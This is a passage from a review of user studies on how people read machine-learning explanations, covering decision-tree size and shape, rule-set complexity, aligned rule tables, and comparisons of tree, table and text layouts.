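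Respondents also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant one tree was much more comprehensible than the other and 0 meant they were equal. The standard style in the survey came from Orange, a data-mining program that draws trees as diagrams with colours and small pie charts. Weka, another data-mining program, draws plainer diagrams.

| Comparison | Average rating in favour of the first |
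|---|---|
| Orange diagram or indented plain text | 2.31 |
| Four leaves or ten | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names or random ones | 1.54 |
| Orange diagram or Weka diagram | 1.1 |
| Ordered layout or random layout | 0.56 |

The ordered layout put shallow branches on the left and deep ones on the right. Almost half of the respondents saw no difference between the two layouts, 42% preferred the ordered one, and fewer than 10% preferred the random one.

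These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether people answered questions faster or more accurately with the styles they preferred. Respondents had also practised on Orange diagrams in the first four tasks, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them towards Orange. The large preference for Orange over plain text could therefore partly reflect familiarity. The comparison of four leaves with ten doesn't have this problem, because both trees used the same style.

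Respondents disagreed about tree shape. When they compared a nine-leaf tree of three-way tests with a two-way version, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had stronger preferences, split evenly between the two trees, which an average rating near zero would have hidden. For two nine-leaf trees with depths of 2 and 4, the average rating was 0.15, and most respondents saw a slight difference or none.

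### When a deeper tree is quicker to use

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of where the leaves are. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves:

$$c_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l d_l,$$

where $n$ is the number of leaves, $d_l$ is the depth of leaf $l$ and $w_l$ is a weight that the designer can choose. The second adds up the branching factors $b_i$ of the tests on the way to each leaf:

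$$c_2 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l \sum_{i \in \text{path}(l)} b_i.$$

The second measure counts the branches a reader has to choose between at every test on the path. In a tree with only two-way tests, this count is twice the first measure, so it adds information only when some tests have more than two branches.

If every leaf has a weight of 1, both measures grow with the number of leaves. The designer can instead weight each leaf by the share of cases that end there. The first measure then becomes the average number of tests needed to classify a case.

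To see why this matters, compare two trees with four leaves each. In the balanced tree, every leaf is at depth 2. The other tree is a chain shaped like the earlier loan example, with leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. Suppose 70% of cases end at the first leaf of the chain, 20% at the second and 5% at each of the last two. The average number of tests is then

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.4.$$

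The balanced tree always takes two tests, whatever the shares.

| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Tree depth | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of leaf depths, every weight 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Average depth, weighted by cases | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Average sum of branching factors, weighted by cases | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The chain is deeper, but most readers would finish sooner because the most common cases end at the first test. Tree depth describes only the longest path, which just one case in ten follows in this example. If the four leaves were equally common, the chain would average 2.25 tests and the balanced tree would be quicker.

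The best shape also depends on who is reading the tree. In the loan tree, the leaf at depth 1 is a refusal, so an official who checks only approvals never uses the short path. With the same shares, approvals end at depth 2 (20% of all cases) and depth 3 (5%), so that official follows 2.2 tests on average and would be better off with the balanced tree. Piltaver and colleagues suggest that designers could also weight leaves by the importance of their class. A hospital, for instance, might want the shortest path to lead to a rare emergency.

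A tree's average path can be shorter than its depth. *ACT* (2025) describes how to build trees whose tests are short written questions. Across several datasets, predictions typically passed through about three nodes, even in trees of depth four.

With every weight set to 1, the sum of leaf depths had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings of the trees, and the sum of branching factors had a correlation of 0.90. Weighting the second measure by cases raised its correlation to 0.94. None of these measures matched the ratings better than the number of leaves did, which is unsurprising when people are rating a whole tree. The measures should be more useful for predicting how long everyday questions take, but Piltaver and colleagues tested them only against ratings.

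### Length, new concepts and repeated terms in rule sets

Rule sets have no root or branches, so readers have to search for the rules that apply. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested which kinds of complexity make this harder. They recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 452. Almost all of the 148 people they excluded had failed the practice questions.

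Participants saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules about its food preferences and a recommended meal. They had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. In a second version, the rules matched symptoms to medicines. Using aliens meant that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Separate groups of participants tested three changes to the rules:

- Length: the rule set had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the result of a rule named two or five kinds of food or medicine.
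- New concepts: the rules used one to five invented concepts. One rule set, for example, defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". Some versions defined a concept by name in a separate line and others wrote out its full meaning wherever it was needed.
- Repeated terms: the facts about the alien appeared between one and five times in the rules.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used the same approach with 900 new recruits and two more tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a suitable meal or medicine themselves. In the counterfactual task, they worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The analysis included only 367 people, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle this kind of logic.

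The next table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds. Both studies counted only the times of correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in a rule's result | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
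| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the facts | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down in all four experiments that tested them. Extra lines clearly slowed people down in both of Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, but did so less consistently in Lage and colleagues' experiments. The 2019 paper reports a significant effect of length only for food, but its table of p-values shows the effect for medicine instead, so the labels may have been swapped in one of the two.

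Repeated terms had little effect. After correction for multiple tests, only the food experiment by Narayanan and colleagues showed a significant increase in time. Lage and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often try to reduce overlap between rules, and suggest that working on length and on how new concepts are introduced would be more useful.

#### Why a new concept costs more than a line

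The figures for lines and concepts aren't directly comparable, because readers could skip many of the lines but none of the concepts. A longer version of the 2019 paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, explains that readers needed every concept in a rule set to reach the answer. Each new concept therefore added a step to the reasoning, much as greater question depth does in a tree. In the length experiment, each fact about the alien appeared three times regardless of the number of lines, so people could skip an extra line once they saw that it mentioned none of these facts. The interface printed the conditions in blue, which probably helped.

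This fits the results from the animal trees. Material that people have to work through slows them down more than material they can ignore. Designers shouldn't assume that a short list of rules that depend on one another will be faster to use than a longer list of independent rules.

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules wrote out the full meaning of a concept than when they used a name for it. This surprised both research teams, who had expected names to help because a name replaces a long condition with a single word. But readers who see a named concept have to find its definition, work out whether it applies and then return to the rule that uses it.

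The result doesn't rule out the idea from memory research that familiar chunks make reasoning easier. "Windy" normally has nothing to do with checking the news, and each question introduced a new alien, so participants couldn't learn the definitions. A familiar term, such as "fever" for a body temperature above a certain limit, might save time. Lage and colleagues call for experiments with more familiar concepts and with concepts that recur more often.

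#### Accuracy, ratings and the type of question

Changes to the rules had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effects. Narayanan and colleagues found that longer rule sets reduced accuracy in the medicine experiment, while additional concepts increased it. They suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully.

Both studies told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably spent more time on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower because people guessed before the time ran out. Longer rules could therefore cause more errors in a busy workplace than they did in these experiments.

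People mostly gave worse ratings to rule sets that took them longer to use. On Narayanan and colleagues' ten-point scale, satisfaction fell by about 0.17 to 0.19 points per line, or roughly 1.4 points between 2 and 10 lines. In the later study, people rated rule sets as harder to use when they had more lines, more terms or more concepts. But Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour if they finish quickly, which may be why they disliked rule sets that slowed them down. People who aren't paid by the task might give different ratings.

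The type of question often mattered more than the size of the rule set. In the length experiments, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, whereas going from 2 to 10 lines added only about 8 or 9 seconds. They were also less accurate on counterfactual questions. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, participants were similarly slower and less accurate on the explain task, which also asked what would have to change, than on the classify task. So someone who wants to know how to get a refused loan approved may need a simpler display than someone who only wants to check the decision.

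### Trees that are too small

According to Lage and colleagues, the 2014 position paper *Comprehensible classification models*, by the computer scientist Alex Freitas, reviews the large body of work that defines interpretability by size and argues that researchers should also consider other measures.

One problem with size, or any measure based on structure alone, is that it doesn't account for the meaning of the names in a tree. When Piltaver and colleagues replaced the names in one tree with random ones, the number of leaves, the depth and the branching factor stayed the same, but respondents found the version with meaningful names clearly easier to understand.

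A tree can also be too simple to be believable. Piltaver and colleagues, citing Freitas and earlier work by Tapio Elomaa, warn that a focus on simplicity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. Suppose a bank cut the loan tree down to its first test, so that it refused anyone who had missed a payment and approved everyone else. A loan officer could follow this tree in seconds, but would find it hard to accept as a reason for lending someone money because it ignores income.

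Narayanan and colleagues describe two studies of other kinds of explanation that support this concern. In a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. In a 2015 study by Bussone and others of systems that advise doctors, short or missing explanations reduced trust, while very detailed ones increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Adding detail can therefore make an explanation more credible without improving people's decisions.

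There is less evidence that people find larger trees easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 50 students compared pairs of models, as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that understanding declines with complexity. Their own results support this interpretation, since over 90% of their respondents found trees with four leaves easier to understand than trees with ten. Accuracy and credibility are stronger arguments against very small trees than ease of reading.

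The accuracy of a small tree can also be misleading. *ACT* gives results for decision trees of depths 3 to 10 on data about customers leaving a bank. The depth-3 tree had the highest accuracy on new cases, at 80.7%, but its F1 score was only 4.5%. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds.) A tree can get such scores by predicting that almost every customer will stay. The depth-10 tree was less accurate, at 77.6%, and slightly better at identifying customers who left, though its F1 score was still poor, at 11.6%.

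Individual leaves can be unreliable even when the tree performs fairly well overall. Nemecek and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior counts will reoffend within two years. On new data, this rule was wrong for 40% of the people it covered, which a reader who sees only the rule could not know.

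They recommend judging a tree by the accuracy of its least accurate leaf as well as by its overall accuracy. On another dataset, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but the least accurate leaf was 57.1% accurate in one and 86.5% accurate in the other. A display could help by showing the accuracy at each leaf. The pie charts in the Orange diagrams similarly show the mix of classes at each node, and most of Piltaver and colleagues' respondents preferred diagrams with these charts.

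### Larger trees and fixed limits

None of these experiments found a size at which people can no longer follow a tree. Piltaver and colleagues couldn't have found an upper limit, because their respondents rated every tree, on average, as easier than "difficult to comprehend", and they warn against applying their results to much larger trees. The rule-set studies each tried only three lengths and fitted straight lines to the results, a method that can't detect a point where reading suddenly becomes harder.

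Recent user studies haven't filled this gap. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to use a decision tree to work out which move it would make in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The study recorded their accuracy, response times and trust over four trials. It used only one tree to keep the task manageable, so it can show whether people could follow that tree but not how tree size affected them.

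Other recent papers work with larger trees but measure only the trees, not how well people can use them. *Literati* (2026) describes trees whose tests can send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch. On one dataset, a tree of this kind with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. Having fewer leaves may make the tree easier to read, but each test is more complicated. "Is income between 20,000 and 40,000, or above 90,000?" takes longer to answer than "Is income above 40,000?" A timed comparison with readers would show whether the smaller tree is quicker to use.

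Researchers still set limits on tree size mostly by convention, as with the limits of five layers or five to nine conditions mentioned earlier. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps depth at six, following previous work on compact trees. A binary tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, almost six times as many as the largest tree in the animal survey. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves.

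That paper also distinguishes the complexity of a whole tree from the complexity of explaining one prediction. A cap on tree depth limits how many tests anyone has to read to follow a single prediction. But each extra level can double the number of leaves, so the cap does much less to limit the effort of understanding the whole tree, and the two kinds of complexity are better measured separately.

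Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes an algorithm that uses the results of user studies to choose among models that predict well. The preferred measure of simplicity tended to differ between datasets, so a rule such as "no more than ten leaves" might suit one application and be a poor guide for another.

The accuracy lost by limiting a tree's depth also varies. *ACT* reports that accuracy on new cases rose from 90.2% at depth 3 to 94.9% at depth 8 for detecting spam, and didn't improve after that. For a diagnosis dataset, accuracy was highest at depth 7 (85.5%, compared with 80.0% at depth 3). Limiting the spam tree to depth 3 would nearly double its errors, from about 5 to 10 in every hundred messages. Whether that is justified depends on how much easier the shallower tree is to use. An experiment could measure this by giving both trees to the same readers, with questions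 typical of their work.

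## Experiments on the layout of trees, tables and rules

Removing tests from a tree to make it smaller often reduces its accuracy, but changing its layout doesn't, because the tests and predictions stay the same. A designer can line up the conditions of a rule set in columns, write them as text or draw them as a tree, and can draw the same tree in several ways. Experiments show that these choices can save readers a lot of time, but their results differ on which form is best.

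### Giving each feature its own column

Software usually prints a rule set as lines of text, but some tools, such as RuleMatrix, arrange the rules in a grid. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports a controlled online experiment, with 338 people from the US and the UK, on whether grids help. The researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment on this question, and they registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

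The rule set had 18 rules over 8 features, with up to three predicates per rule, and each rule predicted a high or low risk of a disease. The rules came from real data about diabetes. In a pilot study, however, people had guessed the answers from what they already knew, so the researchers replaced feature names such as "age" with the names of minerals and invented a disease. Each participant saw one of four layouts:

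- Text list: ordinary lines of text, with no alignment.
- Aligned text: a table with one column per feature and written values.
- Aligned graphics: the same columns, but with a small row of cells in place of each written value. The position and colour of the filled cells show whether the condition covers low, medium or high values.
- Aligned graphics and text: the cells and the written values together.

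Participants watched a four-minute tutorial and passed a quiz before starting. They then answered ten scored questions, each with three answer options. In five, they saw some feature values and had to find a prediction, such as the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with high calcium. In the other five, they saw a prediction and had to find a feature value, such as the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk. The analysis included 303 people after exclusions.

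People with the text list took about 40 seconds per question. The next table shows how the aligned layouts differed from the text list.

| Measure | Aligned text | Aligned graphics | Aligned graphics and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a prediction | −18.4 s | −19.4 s | −18.6 s |
| Time to find a feature value | −7.4 s | −11.5 s | −9.9 s |
| Accuracy in finding a prediction | +3 points | +2 points | +2 points |
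| Accuracy in finding a feature value | 0 points | −2 points | +1 point |
| Confidence in a prediction (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Confidence in a feature value (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.08 |

Alignment cut the time to find a prediction by nearly half and the time to find a feature value by 20% to 30%. Accuracy hardly changed, but it was close to 100% in every group when people looked for predictions, so those questions were too easy to show whether alignment prevents mistakes.

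Yuan and colleagues expected people to feel most confident with the text list because it was familiar, but confidence was slightly higher with most of the aligned layouts. On an effort scale from 1 (high effort) to 5 (low effort), the aligned-text group scored 0.27 points lower than the text-list group. By that scale, the aligned text felt slightly harder to use, but the researchers describe the difference as an improvement. Either they described the scale the wrong way round or they misread the result.

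### What the reader has to search

Three invented rules show why alignment saves time. Suppose someone has high calcium and the reader wants to know what the rules predict. Here are the rules as text:

1. If zinc is low and calcium is high, then high risk.
2. If zinc is high, magnesium is low and iron is high, then high risk.
3. If calcium is low and magnesium is medium, then low risk.

The reader has to look for the word "calcium" in every rule. It is the second feature in rule 1 and the first in rule 3. Rule 2 doesn't mention it, but the reader has to check all three of its features to find that out. In total, the reader reads six feature names, then two calcium values and one prediction, which makes nine items.

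Here are the same rules with feature alignment:

| Zinc | Calcium | Magnesium | Iron | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | | | high risk |
| high | | low | high | high risk |
| | low | medium | | low risk |

Now the reader finds the calcium column at the second heading, looks down three cells and reads one prediction. That is six items, one of which is a blank cell that takes almost no time to read.

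The difference grows with the number of rules. With 18 rules of three predicates each, a reader of the text might have to check as many as 54 feature names. In a table with eight columns, the same search takes at most 8 headings and 18 cells. The text list in the experiment was probably easier to search than these upper limits suggest, because the researchers had put the features in a fixed order. A reader who noticed the order could stop after passing the place where calcium would be.

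The order of the rules may explain why alignment helped less when people looked for a feature value. All the high-risk rules were at the top of every layout. People who needed only those rules could ignore the rest, even in the text list, so there was less searching that alignment could save them.

Graphics seem to have helped a little more with this kind of question, saving about four seconds compared with aligned text. Someone looking for the most common magnesium value has to compare the cells in a column with one another, and matching colours make equal values easy to spot, whereas someone looking for high calcium only has to compare each cell with one known value. Combining graphics with text was slightly slower than using graphics alone, perhaps because people also spent time reading the words. Yuan and colleagues had expected the combination to be fastest.

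### When alignment might not help

All the questions in the experiment were about patterns across several rules, which are easier to see when the rules are aligned in columns. People who receive an explanation often need only one rule, such as the one that led a bank to refuse their loan, and that rule may be easier to read as a sentence than as a row of cells. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that aligned rules can be harder to read individually, because the predicates of one rule may be far apart. If a rule uses only the first and last of eight features, six blank cells separate its two predicates.

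Aligned layouts also take up more space. A table for 18 rules and 8 features has 144 cells, and if each rule has at most three predicates, at least 90 are blank. A rule set with 40 features would need a very wide page or screen. Interactive displays can save some of this space by letting people filter the rules, for example to show only those that mention calcium. Filtering would also remove much of the searching that makes a text list slow, but the experiment used fixed displays.

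The experiment doesn't show whether graphics would speed up an unaligned list, because both graphical layouts were aligned. It also used a single rule set, whose features had only a few ordered values. Alignment saved so much time that it would probably also help with other rule sets of similar size. It may save much less time with the four loan rules, where there is little to search.

### A tree with aligned features

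A table makes it easy to find all the rules that use a feature, but it doesn't show which rules begin with the same conditions. An ordinary tree does show this, but it may test the same feature in several distant places. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) combined the advantages of both in a *feature-aligned tree*, which displays rules that imitate the predictions of a more complicated model.

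Each row of the display is a level of the tree, with the first conditions at the top, and each column is a feature. The loan rule "no missed payment, income under 40,000, has a guarantor" would start in the missed-payment column in the first row, move to the income column in the second and end in the guarantor column in the third. A reader who wanted to know how income affects decisions could look down the income column instead of searching the whole tree.

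Every node is a square whose size shows how many cases it covers. Coloured bands show how many of those cases belong to each class, and shading marks the ones the original model got wrong. When the user points at a node, the display highlights the path to it and writes out the rule.

Yuan and colleagues tested the design on 24 students who had experience with machine learning, using rules for predicting which borrowers would fail to repay a loan. After some training, the students answered four questions about what particular nodes meant and six that required finding a node, such as the one covering the fewest loan applications. Of the 240 answers, 7 were wrong (just under 3%), and no question had more than two wrong answers.

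The students also rated how strongly they agreed that the questions were easy. For questions about meaning, 23 of the 24 agreed, 21 of them at the strongest level. For questions that involved searching, 22 agreed, but only 9 at the strongest level. Searching therefore seems to have taken more effort, although it did not lead to noticeably more mistakes.

The test shows that students with relevant experience can quickly learn to read a feature-aligned tree, but it had no comparison group, so they might have done as well with an ordinary tree. The published results don't include response times.

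Seven data specialists at a bank then used the tree to explore a model of loan applications, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. They could switch between three views of the same rules: the feature-aligned tree, a plain text list and an indented list that grouped rules with the same first condition. Participants kept switching between the views, although Yuan and colleagues had expected each person to settle on one. They used the plain list to check the content of the rules, the indented list to examine rules that shared a first condition, and the tree for the widest range of tasks, including comparing different values of one feature.

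These specialists almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even when the screen showed longer rules. A good layout may therefore help people find a long rule, but they may still not consider all of it.

### Trees, tables and text compared

Researchers compared trees, tables and text as tools for writing computer programs long before explainable AI. Vessey and Weber (1986), in *Structured tools and conditional logic*, tested decision trees, decision tables and structured English, which expresses logic as if-then-else statements in ordinary words. When people had to identify which conditions led to which actions, trees worked best, followed by structured English and then tables. When they had to turn the logic into program code, trees and structured English did equally well, and tables were again the worst.

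The 124 participants were students of computing and information systems. For the task of identifying conditions, they started with a written description and expressed its logic as a tree, a table or structured English themselves. The result therefore says more about which form is easiest to write than about which is easiest to read. (Yuan and colleagues describe the study as finding that structured text beat trees at identifying conditions, but the summary by Vessey and Weber puts trees first.)

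Tables did much better in a later experiment with people who only had to read the logic. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave business students problems to solve with either decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules or oblique rules. An oblique rule combines several features in one calculation, such as "if twice the income plus the savings is above 100,000".

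Students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other forms, and they voted tables the easiest to use. This agreement between preference and performance makes the result more convincing, because the two differ in many display experiments. The students were new to all four forms, so practice with one of them can't explain the advantage. Unlike the other forms, oblique rules require arithmetic, and a better layout would not remove it.

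#### Why tables won one comparison and lost the other

A likely reason for the conflicting results is that the tasks needed different information. A programmer has to decide which condition to test first. The loan tree gives this order: missed payments, then income, then the guarantor. With the loan table, the programmer has to notice that a missed payment settles the decision regardless of the other two columns, and so should be tested first.

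Someone who already has all the facts about an applicant doesn't need the tests to be in order. They can compare the facts with each row of a table until one matches. A table also makes it easy to check whether a guarantor ever makes a difference, because the answer is in a single column. In a tree, the reader has to find every test that mentions a guarantor. The loan tree has only one, but a larger tree may test the same feature on many branches.

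This explanation agrees with cognitive fit theory, which predicts that people do best with a display that matches their task. It also agrees with a 1992 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people simulated investment strategies. Yuan and colleagues report that trees supported people's decisions better than tables did. Following a strategy means going through its conditions in order, so a tree should help.

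But none of these experiments was designed to test the explanation, and they differed in their participants, the logic they used and how they drew each form. A better test would give the same people the same logic as a tree and as a table, and have them use each to classify cases and to look for patterns. If tables were faster for both tasks, the 1986 result would probably have more to do with writing programs than with the structure of a table.

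#### Rules that depend on earlier rules

Ordered rule lists can be hard to read because each "otherwise" means that none of the earlier rules applied. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) compared such a list with a decision tree. Both approximated a model that predicted whether patients had a high risk of diabetes. The participants were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning.

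Across five questions, the students answered more accurately on average with the tree than with the list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger, with 31 nodes. One question required them to identify which part of the logic applied to patients taking medication for arthritis. It was answered correctly by 91% of students using the tree and 65% using the list. Those who answered incorrectly with the list failed to recognise that only its first three lines mattered for these patients. A tree makes this easier to see because a reader following one branch can ignore the others.

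In the second part of the study, the students compared a 15-node tree with a set of independent rules. Both described how to move a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, though with only three questions the study could have missed a real difference. The result is consistent with the idea that text is easier to use when each rule can be understood without the others.

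Lakkaraju and colleagues tested that idea more directly in 2016 by comparing ordered lists with sets of independent rules. According to Yuan and colleagues, people understood the independent rules faster and more accurately. This resembles the finding that invented concepts slow readers down more than extra lines do. With both ordered lists and invented concepts, readers must work through one line before they can use another.

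The comparison by Bastani and colleagues varied more than layout. Different algorithms produced the tree and the list, so the two contained different logic, and the researchers adapted the questions and answer options to fit each one. The researchers could check the answers to four of the five diabetes questions against the original model. The tree's answers matched the model on all four, but the list's matched on only three, so a student who read the list perfectly would still have learned something false about the model.

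Familiarity may also affect these comparisons. All the students could program, and the list looked like a program, so they should have found it easier to read. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (1997) replicated an earlier experiment in which text had worked better than certain graphical notations, and proposed that diagrams might work better for technical people who don't program than for programmers, who have had years of practice with text. A company that tests an explanation only on its own engineers could therefore choose text that its customers would find harder than a diagram.

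### Different ways to draw a tree

Even after choosing a tree, a designer has several ways to draw it. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. Thirty have missed a payment, 40 have missed none and earn enough, 10 earn too little but have a guarantor, and 20 earn too little and have no guarantor. Four common drawings would show the tree as follows:

- An organisation chart draws each node as a box and joins the boxes with lines, usually with the root at the top. All the boxes can be the same size, so the drawing needn't show how many applicants reach each one.
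- An icicle plot draws the root as a bar across the full width. The next layer has two bars directly underneath, covering 30% and 70% of the width for applicants with and without a missed payment. Each further layer divides the bars above it in the same way.
- A tree ring, also called a sunburst chart, is an icicle plot bent into a circle. The root is at the centre and each layer is a ring around it. The applicants with a missed payment take up 30% of the first ring, an angle of 108 degrees.
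- A treemap draws the root as a large rectangle and places the other nodes inside it as smaller rectangles. The applicants with a missed payment take up 30% of the area, and the guarantor test is a rectangle inside the rectangle for the income test.

Woodburn, Yang and Marriott (2019) compared three such drawings in *Interactive Visualisation of Hierarchical Quantitative Data*. They had planned to include the full sunburst chart, but it was the least popular in a six-person pilot study. A circle wastes space on a wide screen, so the sunburst's nodes were smaller and had fewer labels. The researchers replaced it with a half-circle version that has the root at the top centre and the layers fanning out below.

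Twelve people then used the half-circle chart, an icicle plot and a treemap to explore a hierarchy of 7,548 nodes on a large monitor. They could zoom, and each drawing included a small overview of the whole tree. The next table shows the average times for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Icicle plot | Half-circle chart | Treemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a given path to a node | 32.6 s | 35.2 s | 53.0 s |
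| Say how two nodes are related | 20.0 s | 20.6 s | 44.2 s |
| Find the closest ancestor that two nodes share | 20.3 s | 25.8 s | 33.0 s |

People were slowest with the treemap in all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except with the half-circle chart in the last of these tasks. People also liked the treemap's appearance least. In the fourth task, they had to say which of two nodes was larger, and they did about equally well with all three drawings. Woodburn and colleagues had expected the icicle plot to do best, because people judge lengths more accurately than angles or areas. They suspect that the scale they added to each drawing removed this advantage.

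These tasks have close equivalents in decision trees. Readers classify a case by following a path through the tree. To see why two similar applicants got different decisions, they need to find the closest ancestor that the applicants' leaves share, which is the test that separated them. A treemap is a poor choice for either task, because the reader has to work out the path from nested rectangles.

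The experiment did not include an organisation chart, the usual way to draw a decision tree. Barlow and Neville did include one in 2001, when they compared it with the icicle plot, treemap and tree ring as ways to display decision trees. Woodburn and colleagues report that people in that experiment were slower and less accurate with the treemap, and preferred the icicle plot and the organisation chart. The older experiment may be the better guide here because its trees had fewer than 200 nodes, which is small for a study of hierarchies, though still larger than most trees that people use as explanations.

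An icicle plot shows how many cases reach each node, which the loan officer may want to know, but it leaves little room for labels on nodes with few cases. In a plot 20 cm wide, the 10 applicants with a guarantor get a bar 2 cm wide, enough for "approve" at the smallest comfortable letter size. A leaf with 3% of the cases would get 0.6 cm, enough for three letters. In an organisation chart, every box can be wide enough for its label, even if it covers only a few cases.

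#### Straight lines, right angles and circles

In 2011, Burch and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they searched organisation charts for the closest ancestor shared by several marked leaves. The charts came in three layouts. The traditional layout joins nodes with slanted lines, the orthogonal layout uses lines with right angles, and the radial layout puts the root in the middle with branches spreading in all directions.

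Participants did significantly better with the traditional and orthogonal layouts than with the radial one. Their eye movements also showed that they checked their answers more often in the radial layout. *Visual task solution strategies in tree diagrams* (2013) reanalysed the same recordings to examine the strategies people used in each layout.

A radial layout may be harder because the direction towards the root can be up, down, left or right, depending on where the leaf is, whereas in a traditional tree with the root at the top it is always up. The half-circle chart in the 2019 experiment avoids most of this problem, since steps towards its root rarely go down, and it did nearly as well as the icicle plot. Curved layouts may therefore be acceptable if they keep a consistent direction.

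### The position of the root and the use of colour

Most decision trees have the root at the top, but putting it on the left can save a lot of space because labels are wider than they are tall, so they fit together better in a stack than in a row. For example, a tree might have 16 leaves, each with a 12-letter label, with letters 0.17 cm wide, the minimum calculated earlier. The labels would need nearly 33 cm of width side by side, which is more than a landscape A4 page has, but only 8 cm of height if stacked half a centimetre apart.

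A tree with its root on the left also follows the direction in which people read English, but readers may expect the root at the top. In their eye-tracking study, Burch and colleagues drew the traditional and orthogonal layouts with the root on each of the four sides. However, their diagrams showed only the structure of the tree, with no tests to read, so the study couldn't measure the benefit of more room for labels. People reading a decision tree spend much of their time on the text, so larger letters might be worth a short delay in finding the root.

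Many tools colour the nodes of a tree by class, for example blue for "approve" and orange for "refuse". This should help readers find all the leaves with a given prediction without reading every label. The feature-aligned tree used colour this way, and nearly all the students found the nodes they were looking for, but none tried a version without colour. The diagrams that Piltaver and colleagues' respondents preferred were also coloured by class, but they differed from the alternatives in other ways.

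Woodburn and colleagues used different hues for different branches, to help people see which part of the hierarchy they were in. A decision tree that did the same couldn't easily use colour to show its predictions as well. For small trees, colouring by class is probably more useful, since people can see the branches from the lines.

In the aligned graphics of the 2021 rule experiment, the position of a filled cell indicates whether a value is low, medium or high, and the colour repeats the same information. A reader who can't distinguish the colours compares rules somewhat more slowly but can still read every value. Coloured leaves in a tree can also be read without colour if each is labelled "approve" or "refuse".

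### Spacing between nodes and rules

No experiment seems to have separated the effect of spacing from the effects of alignment and size. In the 2021 experiment, the aligned layouts had columns, wider gaps between predicates and a larger total area than the text list. Because all three changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the savings of 7 to 19 seconds.

Alignment probably accounts for most of the saving, because wider gaps in a text list wouldn't reduce the number of feature names a reader has to check. But research on crowding suggests that wider gaps help people recognise words they aren't looking at directly. The empty space in the aligned rules may therefore have helped some readers find the right column or the next filled cell.

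The tree-drawing experiments have the same limitation, because the charts they compare differ in more than one way. People were no faster with a half-circle chart than with an icicle plot, even though the half-circle chart gives deep nodes more room. But it also bends the layers and tilts the labels, which could cancel out any benefit from the extra room.

An experiment could separate these effects by showing one rule set as an aligned table and as a text list, each in a version with narrow gaps and a version with wide gaps. All four versions would use the same letter size. If spacing matters by itself, people should be faster with the wide text list than with the narrow one. The wide table might be slower than the narrow one for questions about a single rule, because readers' eyes would have to cross more empty space without slipping into the row above or below.

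For trees, the equivalent experiment would keep the shape, labels and letter size constant and change only the distance between nodes. It should include questions of different depths. Readers must find another label at each extra level, so if wider spacing makes labels easier to find, the benefit should grow with depth. At some point, however, the tree would no longer fit on the screen, and scrolling would take more time than the wider spacing saved.

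## Experiments comparing pictures, words and combinations of the two

Replacing a chart with a paragraph usually changes an explanation's content as well as its format. Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application. A bar chart might show the scores of eight features, while a letter might read "We refused your loan mainly because you missed a payment." The letter mentions only one feature and adds a causal claim. If applicants understand the letter better, the reason could be the words, the shorter content or both. A fair test would compare the chart with a text that gives all eight scores and makes the same comparisons.

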